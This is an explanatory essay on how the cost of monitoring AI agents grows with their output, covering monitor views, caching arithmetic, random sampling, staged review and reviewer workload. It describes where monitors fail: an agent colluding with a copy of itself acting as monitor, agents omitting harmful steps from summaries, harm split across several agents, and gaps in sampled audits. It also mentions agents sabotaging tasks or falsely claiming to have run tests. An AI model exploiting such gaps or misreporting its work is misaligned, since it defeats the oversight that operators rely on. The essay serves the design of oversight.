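# How the Cost of Monitoring AI Agents Grows with Their Output

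## What monitoring an AI agent involves and what has to be paid for

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a browser. Monitoring an agent means checking its actions, and often the reasoning it writes along the way, for unwanted behaviour such as deleting files without being asked, leaking a password or secretly sabotaging its task. The monitor is the model or program that does this checking, and people usually review what it flags. Agents can write far more than anyone has time to read, so anyone running them at scale needs to know how much computation and human time monitoring takes, how much delay it adds, and how these change as the agents produce more.

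Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent takes 200 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to the record of its run. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. The full record is 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to read it.

The numbers in this example are round, but they describe a realistic run that is long without being extreme. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, generated workplace tasks for training agents and recorded a mean of 84,292 tokens and 42.1 tool calls per run, or about 2,000 tokens per call. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a collection of long tasks on desktop computers, the median run has 121 steps and 83 of the runs have at least 200. One coding session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took more than 1,000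 steps.

The trajectory of a run is the full record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split one coding agent's trajectories on 500 real software problems into phases. Going by their proportions, a 200-step run would have roughly 20 steps of planning and setting up, 61 of searching the code and reading files, 67 of editing and debugging, 33 of running tests, and 19 of cleaning up and writing a summary. Some steps are nearly all chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Others consist of a one-line command followed by pages of test output. Much of the trajectory is therefore text the agent didn't write, and some of it may come from strangers if the agent opens a web page or an email.

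Providers charge most per token for output, less for fresh input, and least for input that the model has processed recently and the provider has kept in a cache. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that a model takes in its input in one phase and then produces its output one token at a time. A monitor usually processes much more input than it produces output. For example, it might take in all 400,000 tokens and return a score and two sentences.

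### What the monitor reads

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three components: its view (which parts of the trajectory it reads), its cadence (at which points it makes a judgement) and its scoring function (how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score). Whoever sets up the monitor chooses all three, and the view and cadence determine much of the cost before they pick a model.

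The narrowest view commonly given to a monitor includes only the agent's actions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a check of roughly this kind into its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision, and they remove tool results because these can carry hostile instructions planted by outsiders. A narrow view also costs less, because the monitor reads fewer tokens. If the tool call makes up 200 of the 2,000 tokens in each step of the example run, the monitor reads 40,000 tokens instead of 400,000.

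Monitoring can also include the agent's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues for this because a model that reasons in human language may write down an intent to misbehave. The paper also says that this kind of monitoring is imperfect and may be fragile. The method works only while the reasoning stays readable and has some relation to what the agent does.

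A monitor can also work without reading the agent's text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. The agent computes these numbers anyway, so a probe of the kind in *The Agent Knew* (2026) needs no extra model calls or tokens. It does need access to the model's internals, which a company renting someone else's model normally lacks.

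Agents differ in monitorability, which is how readily a monitor can detect an agent's misbehaviour from its reasoning, actions and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how a developer can get reasoning that is easier to follow by running a smaller model that reasons at greater length in place of a larger model that reasons briefly. This requires extra computation or gives up some capability, a loss the paper calls a monitorability tax. The tax is easy to overlook because it makes the agent more expensive or slightly worse and isn't recorded as a monitoring expense.

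Developers also have to choose which model reads the agent's output. The most capable model available is often the same model as the agent. If the agent may be working against its overseers, a copy of it may be doing so too, and could approve bad behaviour. Developers therefore want a trusted monitor, meaning one they judge unlikely to work against them. They usually trust a model because it is less capable than the agent and too weak to carry out a scheme of its own. Such a model tends to be smaller and therefore cheaper. Pramod and colleagues estimate that per-token prices differ by roughly a factor of ten across model tiers. But a weaker monitor may miss what a stronger one would catch.

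### When it checks, and how much

The strictest form of monitoring checks each action before it takes effect. For a long time, a person did this by clicking "approve", but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Fixing one bug could require a person to approve 200 actions. A monitor model can approve them instead, but the agent has to wait for each check.

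The monitor can also read shortly behind the agent, or review the finished trajectory hours or days later. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* uses the term offline monitoring for any review after the actions have run. In this setup, monitor models read the transcripts and flag some, and people judge the flagged ones. The agent never has to wait for the review, but some harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks.

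How much a late alarm matters depends on the harm. Pramod and colleagues describe a 72-message conversation in which a user steers an agent, one innocent-looking request at a time, into stealing a company's financial data. The agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, and the data leaves at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would stop harmless work and one at message 71 would come after the theft, so the useful alarms fall in between. By contrast, if an agent makes a bad edit to a file under version control, someone can undo it the next morning with little lost.

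In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) turn this into a rule for Google DeepMind's own agents, with delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and real-time blocking for particularly dangerous ones. The rule helps keep costs down if irreversible actions are rare, and there is some evidence that they are. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 200-step run would contain one or two irreversible actions. But the figure is an average over very different uses, and an agent that emails customers all day will take irreversible actions far more often.

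Coverage is the share of agent activity that any monitor examines. It can fall below 100% because the operator samples whole runs, say one in ten, or because some steps within a run skip the check. Claude Code skips steps. It allows file reads and text searches unchecked because they are on a fixed list of safe tools, and edits inside the project folder because version control makes them reviewable. The checking model examines the rest: shell commands, web fetches, and changes outside the project. In the example run, most of the 61 steps spent reading and searching would cost nothing to monitor if the agent used the built-in tools for them.

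Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that companies should set coverage by risk, so that an agent running compliance checks on loan applications gets much closer attention than one summarising meeting notes. They say engineering budgets currently drive the decision. Either way, lower coverage saves money because reviewers read less, and a sampled audit cannot show what happened in the runs they skipped.

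### The parts of the cost

There are five things to pay for: computation, storage of logs, delay to the agent, work interrupted by false alarms, and human review.

Computation is the easiest cost to calculate. Pramod and colleagues multiply the tokens the monitor reads by the input price and the tokens it writes by the output price, then add the two. The total depends heavily on how often the monitor rereads the record from the beginning, since doing so at every step costs far more than reading it once. Some of the monitors in that benchmark score each point five times and average the results, which multiplies the output tokens by five. Asking a monitor to reason before it answers can lengthen its output ten- or a hundredfold. The person running the agent doesn't always pay these costs. When Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, it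 also stopped charging them for the extra tokens and covered the cost itself, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The cost of storage is harder to estimate. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use of the agents that sign up its clients, and they argue that storing and processing all of it becomes impractical. The amount of text alone can't be the reason, because the example trajectory is roughly two megabytes of plain text, less than a single phone photograph. However, the volume grows quickly if the bank saves each model call in full, because every new call includes the agent's whole history, and the first step is therefore stored 200 times. Screenshots add more. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that the data is held by several companies that don't share it, so part of the expense is collecting it in one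 place.

Monitoring delays an agent only when the agent has to wait for a verdict. A two-second check before each of 200 actions would add almost seven minutes to the run, which would annoy a programmer watching the screen but would not matter in an overnight run.

False alarms interrupt harmless work. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that a monitor flags. It is easily confused with the rate per action, which can be much lower. If a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless run of 200 actions at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

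How much an interruption disrupts the work depends on what happens next. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and the agent tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

Escalation means passing a suspicious case from a cheap check to a more expensive one, and the last stage is review by a person. The reviewer has to work out what the agent was doing, whether it was acceptable and what to do about it. For a loan decision or a database migration, that takes someone who knows the subject. Such reviewers are scarce, so the number of cases they can handle tends to determine how the earlier checks are set up. Pramod and colleagues, for example, have the operator set the monitor's threshold according to how many false alarms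 people have time to review. Real misuse is rare, so nearly everything in the reviewers' queue will be harmless.

### Total bill, overhead and human hours

People who say monitoring is getting cheaper or more expensive may mean any of three quantities. The total bill is what an operator spends on monitoring over some period, including reviewers' wages. Monitoring overhead is the computation used for monitoring, as a percentage of the computation used by the monitored agents. Human hours are the time people spend reviewing.

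Overhead figures need care because overhead is a ratio, and authors choose different denominators. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), for example, compares the time its monitor takes with the time of the accompanying agent step, which it fixes at 256 generated tokens. The same monitor would show a lower overhead if the step were longer.

The table describes a hypothetical company whose agents all do runs like the one above. Its monitor reads each trajectory once, at $2.50 per million tokens at first, falling to $1 and then $0.50. Each flagged run takes a reviewer 15 minutes, at $80 an hour.

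| | At the start | After growth | After a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent computation per run | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| Monitor computation per run | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Share of runs flagged | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| **Monitoring overhead** | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| **Human hours per day** | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total bill per day** | $1,400 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

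During the growth phase, overhead falls by more than half and the monitor raises half as many alarms per run, but the company pays over four times as much for monitoring and needs five times the reviewing hours. After the price cut, the bill drops by a third, but overhead rises fivefold because the agents got cheaper faster than the monitor did. Reviewing time stays at 25 hours because people still open 100 flagged runs a day, and their wages now make up half the bill.

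## How the cost of reading everything grows with the length of the record

Most of a monitor's computation goes to reading, so the total depends on how long the agent's run is and how often the monitor rereads the record from the beginning. Let T be the number of steps and k the number of tokens each step adds to the record. For the coding agent fixing a bug, T is 200 and k is 2,000.

If the monitor reads the record once, after the run, it reads kT tokens, or 400,000. This total grows linearly with the number of steps, so doubling the steps doubles the tokens read.

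A monitor that approves actions one at a time has to know what led up to each action. The simplest way to arrange this is to send it the whole record so far at every step. It then reads 2,000 tokens after step 1, 4,000 after step 2, and so on up to 400,000 after step 200. The total is

k(1 + 2 + … + T) = kT(T + 1)/2,

or 40.2 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as in the single reading. This cost is roughly quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the number of steps. With 400 steps, the single reading doubles to 800,000 tokens, while re-reading at every step roughly quadruples to 160.4 million.

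As a compromise, the monitor can re-read the record every ten steps, which takes 4.2 million tokens for the 200-step run. The agent can then take ten actions between readings. The token count still grows close to quadratically, since a 400-step run takes 16.4 million.

Monitoring cost grows in proportion to the number of runs, so ten runs of 200 steps cost ten times as much to monitor as one, however often the monitor reads. But if the monitor re-reads the whole record at every step, a single run of 2,000 steps would cost about a hundred times as much as a 200-step run monitored the same way.

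A few very long runs can therefore account for nearly all of the monitoring cost. Suppose a company's agents do nine tasks of 20 steps and one of 400. The long task makes up 69% of the monitor's reading if the monitor reads each record once, and 98% if it re-reads the record so far at every step. Real use is at least this uneven. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their everyday work. The median session had 15 steps that followed a tool call, but one session in a hundred had more than 1,100. The agents' own costs were similarly uneven, with a median of $0.61 per session and a mean of $9.70. An operator who sets a monitoring budget based on a typical session will set aside far too little.

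The length of a run is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that token use on the same task could differ by up to 30 times between runs. Agents' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. The most expensive runs weren't more successful than the mid-priced ones. Agents in the most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often, and a monitor that reads everything has to read each repetition.

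### Discounts for text the model has already processed

Prompt caching makes re-reading much cheaper. As a model processes text, it computes an internal state for each token, and the provider can store these states for a while. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses the stored states and processes only the new text. Providers pass on much of the saving as a discount.

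Suppose cached text costs a tenth as much as new text. The monitor that re-reads at every step still takes in 40.2 million tokens, but only 400,000 of them are new to it. The other 39.8 million cost as much as 3.98 million new ones, so the bill is equivalent to about 4.4 million new tokens. If c is the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal input price, the cost is

kT + c × kT(T − 1)/2.

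*Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening agents' context, estimates input costs with the same kind of sum. It also counts a cached token as a tenth of a new one and adds the full price of the tokens that a summarising model reads.

Caching lowers the bill by almost nine-tenths here, but it doesn't remove the quadratic term. A 400-step run costs as much as 16.8 million new tokens, nearly four times the cost of the 200-step run. The quadratic growth is easy to miss on short runs, because up to about 20 steps the new text costs more than all the re-reading.

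Cached text still commonly costs a tenth of the normal input price, though it is now cheaper on some models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a tenth for most Claude models as of November 2026, a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model. OpenAI charges a tenth for GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth for GPT-6.1 Sol, and its rate card for enterprise customers lists a twentieth for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. On Claude models, adding text to the cache costs 25% more than the normal input price. With that surcharge, monitoring the example run at every step costs as much as 4.5 million new tokens if cached text is priced at a tenth, 2.5 million at a twentieth, and 1.5 million at a fortieth.

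These figures assume that the earlier text is always in the monitor's cache. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and filling an hour-long one costs twice the input price. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, a request to the agent took 4.3 minutes and 8.8 model calls on average, or about half a minute per call. A monitor that runs every tenth step would therefore run about every five minutes, and the cache would sometimes have expired.

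Google instead charges by the hour to store tokens in the cache. On one of its Gemini Flash models, storing a million tokens costs $0.50 an hour until the end of 2026, and each reading from the cache saves $0.675. If more than about 80 minutes pass between readings, it's cheaper to let the cache lapse and pay the full price again.

Across all the sessions in *TraceLab*, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. At that rate, monitoring the example run at every step would cost the equivalent of 5.6 million new tokens instead of 4.4 million. Most cache misses came after a person had paused to read, think or type. A monitor would have the same pauses, since it has nothing new to read while the agent waits for its user.

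Caching also requires the beginning of the text to stay the same. If an operator deletes old tool output to shorten the monitor's prompt, everything after the deletion counts as new, and the deletion can cost more than it saves. For agents, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. A monitor without tools can't reread the deleted text, so it would avoid those extra turns but might overlook something important.

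Long prompts can also carry a surcharge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs double for all of its input, so reading the 400,000-token record once would cost $8 instead of $4. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current Claude model, costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. An operator could give it the record in five pieces of 80,000 tokens and pay four cents in total, but a monitor that sees one piece at a time may miss a plan that runs across several.

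### What the monitor writes

A monitor that reasons before giving a verdict also adds output charges, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on current Claude models and on GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning adds little to the total if the monitor reads the whole record only once. For example, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 10,000 input tokens, which adds 2.5% to the cost of reading.

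When a monitor gives a verdict at every step, its reasoning can become the largest part of the bill. At 500 tokens per verdict, it writes 100,000 tokens over the run, which cost more than reading the entire record once at full price. At 5,000 tokens per verdict, it writes 1 million tokens, which cost as much as 5 million input tokens. That is more than the cost of all its reading when cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the full price. The cost of reasoning grows in proportion to the number of verdicts if the monitor discards its reasoning after each one. If it keeps the reasoning in the prompt, it has to re-read that too.

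### Why overhead can stay level while the bill soars

The agent also re-reads its record, since each of its model calls normally includes the whole history. In *TraceLab*, the median model call took in about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and produced 214. At list prices, re-reading cached text made up 59.5% of the agents' cost, new text 29.2%, and output 11.2%. Context grew by an average of 1,719 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex, excluding steps where it shrank, so the 2,000 in the example is about right.

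The agent and the monitor both re-read the record, so the cost of monitoring can rise without raising the overhead, which is that cost as a share of the agent's own. Suppose the agent runs on Opus 5.5 and writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, close to the *TraceLab* average. At Anthropic's prices, its run costs about $12: $8 for cached text, $2 for new text and $2 for output. The table gives the monitor's reading cost for that run, with the overhead in brackets.

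| Monitor model | Once at the end | Every tenth step, cached | Every step, cached | Every step, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.80 (7%) | $1.38 (12%) | $4.98 (42%) | $80 (670%) |
| Opus 5.5 | $1.60 (13%) | $2.76 (23%) | $9.96 (83%) | $161 (1,340%) |
| Fable 5.2 | $3.20 (27%) | $4.76 (40%) | $11.96 (100%) | $322 (2,690%) |

The cost depends more on how often the monitor reads the record than on which model it uses. Checking every step with Sonnet 5.5 costs more than reading the record once with Fable 5.2. If the single reading can wait, Anthropic's batch service halves its price, which brings the overhead for Sonnet 5.5 down to about 3%. When the monitor reads at every step, most of the cost comes from cached text, which is priced the same for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 therefore costs only 20% more than Opus 5.5 in this role, even though its price for new text is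 twice as high.

The overhead of reading a run once falls as runs get longer, because the monitor's cost grows linearly and the agent's grows faster. For Sonnet 5.5 watching an Opus 5.5 agent, the overhead is 13% on a run of 50 steps, 7% on 200 steps and 4% on 400. If the monitor instead reads the whole record at every step, the overhead rises from 33% to 42% to 45% for the same run lengths, and levels off at 50%, the ratio of the two models' cached prices. In this example, a company's monitoring bill could therefore almost quadruple when runs double in length, while its reported overhead stays nearly the same.

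Prices have been falling fast, which lowers the total bill, but a price cut that applies equally to both models doesn't change the overhead. If every price in the example halved, the monitor and the agent would each cost half as much. To lower the overhead, the operator has to use a monitor that is cheaper relative to the agent, have it read less often or have it write less. A better discount on cached text can even raise the overhead, because it saves the agent a lot and saves nothing for a monitor that reads the text only once. These percentages compare list prices, which are only a rough guide to the computation involved.

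The overhead levels off only while the agent re-reads its full history, which it can't keep doing on very long runs. When the context nears the model's limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions. Each compaction sharply reduces the agent's cost per step, but the cost of a monitor that reads the full record keeps growing, so from then on overhead rises with the length of the run. The monitor could read the agent's summary instead, but a misbehaving agent may have left out what the monitor needs.

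A long enough record also won't fit in the monitor's prompt. Most current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, enough for 500 steps like those in the example. The coding session of more than 1,000 steps in *SWE-INTERACT* would probably be too long to read at once, so the operator would have to split or summarise it.

### Token counts from a working monitor

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives one of the more detailed token counts for a monitor that checks every step. The monitor looks for agents that drift from the user's task, for example by reading files nobody asked them to read. Before the run, it calls a model twice to work out what the task permits and what would count as finishing it. It then makes one call per step, with a prompt that contains the task, the current step, a summary of progress so far and a summary of recent history, but not the full record.

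With this design, token use should be a fixed amount plus a roughly constant amount per step, and the audit of 241 runs fits this pattern. The calls before the run used 2,300 to 3,400 tokens, and each step used 3,600 to 4,700.

| Type of task | Average steps | Monitor tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 6.0 | 31,875 |
| Clinical database queries | 8.1 | 31,627 |
| Desktop computer use | 9.6 | 37,355 |

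He and colleagues conclude that length accounts for most of the cost. The desktop runs were the longest and used the most tokens. The financial runs were the shortest but used slightly more tokens than the clinical runs because each step contained denser material. About 90% of the tokens were input. Output tokens currently cost five times as much as input tokens, so the remaining 10% would make up about a third of the bill.

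If its token use per step stayed the same over 200 steps, this monitor would use between 720,000 and 950,000 tokens. That is about twice as many as a single reading of the example record, and roughly a fiftieth of the number needed to re-read everything at every step. Even with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, full re-reading would cost as much as 4.4 million tokens at full price, well above the cost of this monitor.

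However, the longest run in the collection had only 18 steps. Over so few steps, the quadratic term would be small, so the audit supports the linear formula but can't test the quadratic one. The summaries may have to grow on longer runs, or lose details that turn out to matter. On these short runs, seeing less of the record didn't seem to hurt the monitor's performance. It detected drift far better than a general safety monitor that read the complete record, although only He and colleagues' monitor was designed for this kind of failure.

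### Many agents working at once

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Dividing work this way can reduce how much a monitor has to read. If ten agents split the 200-step job into 20 steps each, a monitor that rereads each agent's record separately at every step processes 4.2 million tokens instead of 40.2 million. The actual reduction would be smaller, since each agent needs its own instructions and several may read the same files.

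However, harmful behaviour can be spread across agents. One agent might copy a password into a shared file while setting up a program, and another might publish that file as part of a release. Neither record looks alarming when read without the other. If the monitor re-reads the combined record whenever any of the ten agents acts, the total returns to 40.2 million tokens.

The difference is larger when every agent does a full-length run. For ten agents with 200 steps each, separate re-reading takes 402 million tokens and joint re-reading takes about 4 billion. With N such agents, separate re-reading takes N times as many tokens as for one agent, and joint re-reading takes about N² times as many.

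Reading all the records together once, at the end, avoids the quadratic growth, but the combined record soon becomes too long for any current model. A thousand agents with 400,000 tokens each produce 400 million tokens, 400 times what fits in a million-token prompt. Comparing the records two at a time doesn't scale either, because ten agents make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500.

The monitor could read only the messages the agents send each other. If each of the thousand agents sends the lead agent a 1,000-token report, the monitor reads only a million tokens. But it would miss agents influencing each other through shared files, and an agent could leave the harmful step out of its report. There appear to be no published measurements of the cost of joint monitoring, so it's unclear how much of the interaction a monitor has to read in practice.

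### Storing the logs

Storage costs follow the same formulas as reading costs. A log that contains each step once grows with kT, and one that contains every model call in full grows quadratically.

Anthropic estimates on its pricing page that a 10-kilobyte web page contains about 2,500 tokens, or one token for every four bytes. At that ratio, the example record takes up 1.6 megabytes if the log contains each step once, and about 160 megabytes if it contains every call in full. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day to store files that its models can search, and a plain archive usually costs much less. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring of its Fable models. Storing the record for 30 days at OpenAI's price would cost about half a cent for the shorter log and 48 cents for the longer one.

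A company with 10,000 such runs a day would pay about $48 a day to store the records in the compact form, or $4,800 in the repetitive form. Having Sonnet 5.5 read every record once would cost $8,000 a day, or $4,000 at the batch price.

Mann (2026), in *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor*, warns that agents' growing logs could overwhelm budgets. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies record meaningful events at the right level of detail rather than every reasoning step and tool call. If a text log contains each step only once, though, leaving out the reasoning saves at most a fraction of a cent per run and prevents anyone from checking the agent's chain of thought later. Removing repeated history would save almost a hundred times as much without losing any information. Screenshots and recordings are larger, so choosing what to keep affects the bill more.

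## How far sampling and staged review can cut the cost

An operator who can't afford a close reading of every run has two main ways to save money. One is to review a random sample and leave the rest unread. The other is to give every run a cheap check and closely read only the ones that look suspicious.

Operators with little traffic may not need sampling or staged review. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the causes of faults on a large cloud platform, with hundreds of runs a day and several dozen steps in each. Small models on the company's own machines could evaluate all of this traffic within the normal budget, and do it again whenever engineers changed a prompt. The accuracy of these evaluations is unknown because the company had no labelled data to compare the verdicts with.

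The choice is harder at a million runs a day, because having Sonnet 5.5 read every record once would cost $800,000 a day if each run were as long as the 200-step example.

### Reviewing a random sample

Suppose ten of the million runs are bad, and the company reviews a random 5%, or 50,000 runs. Reading them now costs $40,000 a day. The sample contains half a bad run on average, so on many days it contains none.

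Each bad run has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the reviewers see at least one bad run on 40% of days. In general, if there are b bad runs and the company reviews a fraction s of all runs, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵇ.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad run they read. If they recognise only seven in ten, the 5% sample works like a 3.5% sample, and the chance falls from 40% to 30%.

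Over a week with 70 bad runs, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 97% with a perfect reviewer, so the company would soon learn that it had a problem. But on average, 19 bad runs go unreviewed before the sample includes one. That may be acceptable if each bad run sends a badly worded email, but not if each one deletes a customer's database.

The company has to review 26% of its traffic to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad runs on the same day. If there is only one bad run, it has to review 95%, so sampling saves almost nothing.

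Sampling works much better for common problems. Suppose 1% of runs contain some lesser fault, such as an agent claiming to have run tests that it skipped. A random sample of 10,000 runs would contain about 100 of these, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2% with 95% confidence. This precision depends almost entirely on how many runs the company reviews, so 10,000 reviews would still be enough if traffic grew to 10 million runs a day.

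The cost of measuring how often a common problem occurs can stay flat as agents produce more. But catching a given share of bad runs by random review costs more as output grows, because reviewers have to read the same share of all runs.

Sampling also works better when bad runs come in clusters. If a hostile web page misleads 500 agents in one day, a 5% sample will include about 25 of those runs.

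### What a clean sample leaves open

Even if the reviewers read 50,000 runs and find nothing wrong, some of the runs they didn't read that day may be bad. Statisticians estimate the upper limit with a shortcut called the rule of three. If n randomly chosen runs contain no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The 3 comes from setting the limit at the rate of bad runs that would give a clean sample only a 5% chance. If a fraction p of runs are bad, the chance that n reviewed runs are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A clean sample of 50,000 runs therefore still allows for up to about 60 bad runs in that day's million, six times as many as in the example. If the reviewer recognises only seven bad runs in ten, the limit rises to about 86.

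Clean samples from different days can be combined if the rate of bad runs stays steady. After 30 clean days, the company has reviewed 1.5 million runs, and the limit falls to two bad runs per million. After 60, it falls to one per million. But few companies will leave their agents unchanged for that long, and a new model or a new kind of task can change the rate suddenly.

Testing before release has the same problem. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs will rarely surface in testing but will almost certainly appear after release. Unlike someone reading logs, though, testers can deliberately make the failure more common.

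*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this with importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of a model, collect its answers, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate the probability of harmful answers that the original model gives about once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain no such answer 95% of the time. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Pernice and Aranguri report a 30-fold reduction on the small open model Qwen 3 4B, using a blend of the model and a less safety-trained variant.

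Such estimates could help a company decide how much monitoring it needs, but they don't identify which of yesterday's million runs were bad. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files, websites and people it encounters, which are hard to reproduce in a test.

### Starting with a cheap check

In staged review, the expected cost per run is the cost of each stage times the share of runs that reach it:

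C = c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and f₂ the share of runs that reach the second.

Suppose Claude Haiku 5.5 reads each run's 400,000-token record in five pieces, for a total of four cents, and flags 2% of runs. Fable 5.2, at $3.20 per record, then reads all the flagged runs and a random 5% of the rest, which comes to 6.9% of all runs (2% plus 5% of the remaining 98%). The expected cost is $0.04 + 0.069 × $3.20, or about 26 cents per run, compared with $3.20 if Fable 5.2 read everything. For an agent that costs $12 per run, this lowers the monitoring overhead from 27% to about 2%.

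The random 5% lets the operator estimate how many bad runs the first stage misses. If the second stage sees only flagged runs, the operator can find false alarms but not misses, and a first stage that misses nine bad runs in ten can look as good as one that misses none. Suppose the first stage flags 800 runs that turn out to be bad, and the random check finds another ten among the unflagged runs. Since the check covers one unflagged run in 20, those ten suggest about 200 misses in total, and the operator can estimate that the first stage catches around 80% of bad runs.

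The random check of unflagged runs takes up most of the budget. Of the 26 cents, four go to the first stage, about six to the flagged runs, and nearly 16 to the random check. Cutting the random check from 5% to 0.5% would lower the total to 12 cents, but more bad runs could go undetected. By the rule of three, if the operator checks 49,000 unflagged runs and finds no bad ones, up to about 60 bad runs a day could still have been missed. If the operator checks only 4,900, that limit rises to about 600.

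The random check is also of little use for very rare failures. If only ten runs are bad and the first stage catches eight, the check has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the other two. So developers also plant synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm they worry about, and count how many the monitors flag.

GovAI points out that that count can mislead if it covers only the first stage, because later filters can discard transcripts that an earlier one flagged. If the first stage flags 90% of attacks, the second passes on 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they receive, the whole process catches about 65%. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish both figures, along with the share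 that reviewers escalate, the delay before detection, and the fraction of model outputs that they monitor.

Later stages can't catch a bad run that the first stage fails to flag. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) uses this dependence to tune a detector with several levels. Each level receives only what the previous one flagged, so the first level's threshold controls the trade-off between the share of attacks caught and the processing time. A lower threshold passes more attacks on to the later, more careful checks, but also more harmless traffic, which adds processing time.

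Staging has produced large savings in practice. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check conversations with its models for violations of a written set of rules. The classifiers originally added 23% to computing costs, but Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. If the expensive analysis still adds 23% to the cost of the traffic it checks, it can run on at most about 4% of traffic. However, these classifiers were built to detect people misusing a model, in conversations that are usually much shorter than an agent's trajectory.

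The first check can be an activation probe, which can cost less than any reading of the text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that deployed safety systems now use these probes as a low-cost layer, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the first of several layers.

The formula can underestimate the cost of staging if c₂ is averaged over all runs. It should be averaged over only the runs that reach the second stage, which may be longer than usual. Longer runs give the monitor more chances to make a mistake, so one that wrongly flags one harmless step in 10,000 will flag about 2% of harmless 200-step runs and 4% of harmless 400-step runs. Doubling the length would double both the share of harmless runs that reach the second stage and the cost of reading each one, so the second-stage cost of reviewing false alarms would quadruple.

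For runs of a given length, staged review divides the cost of monitoring by a constant. The total is much lower, but it still grows in proportion to the number of runs.

### False alarms and reviewers' hours

If the automatic checks together send 0.1% of harmless runs to a reviewer, a million runs a day produce about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or a full working day for about 31 people. If ten of the million runs are bad, only about one alert in a hundred will be real even if the monitors catch all ten, and reviewers may find it hard to stay attentive.

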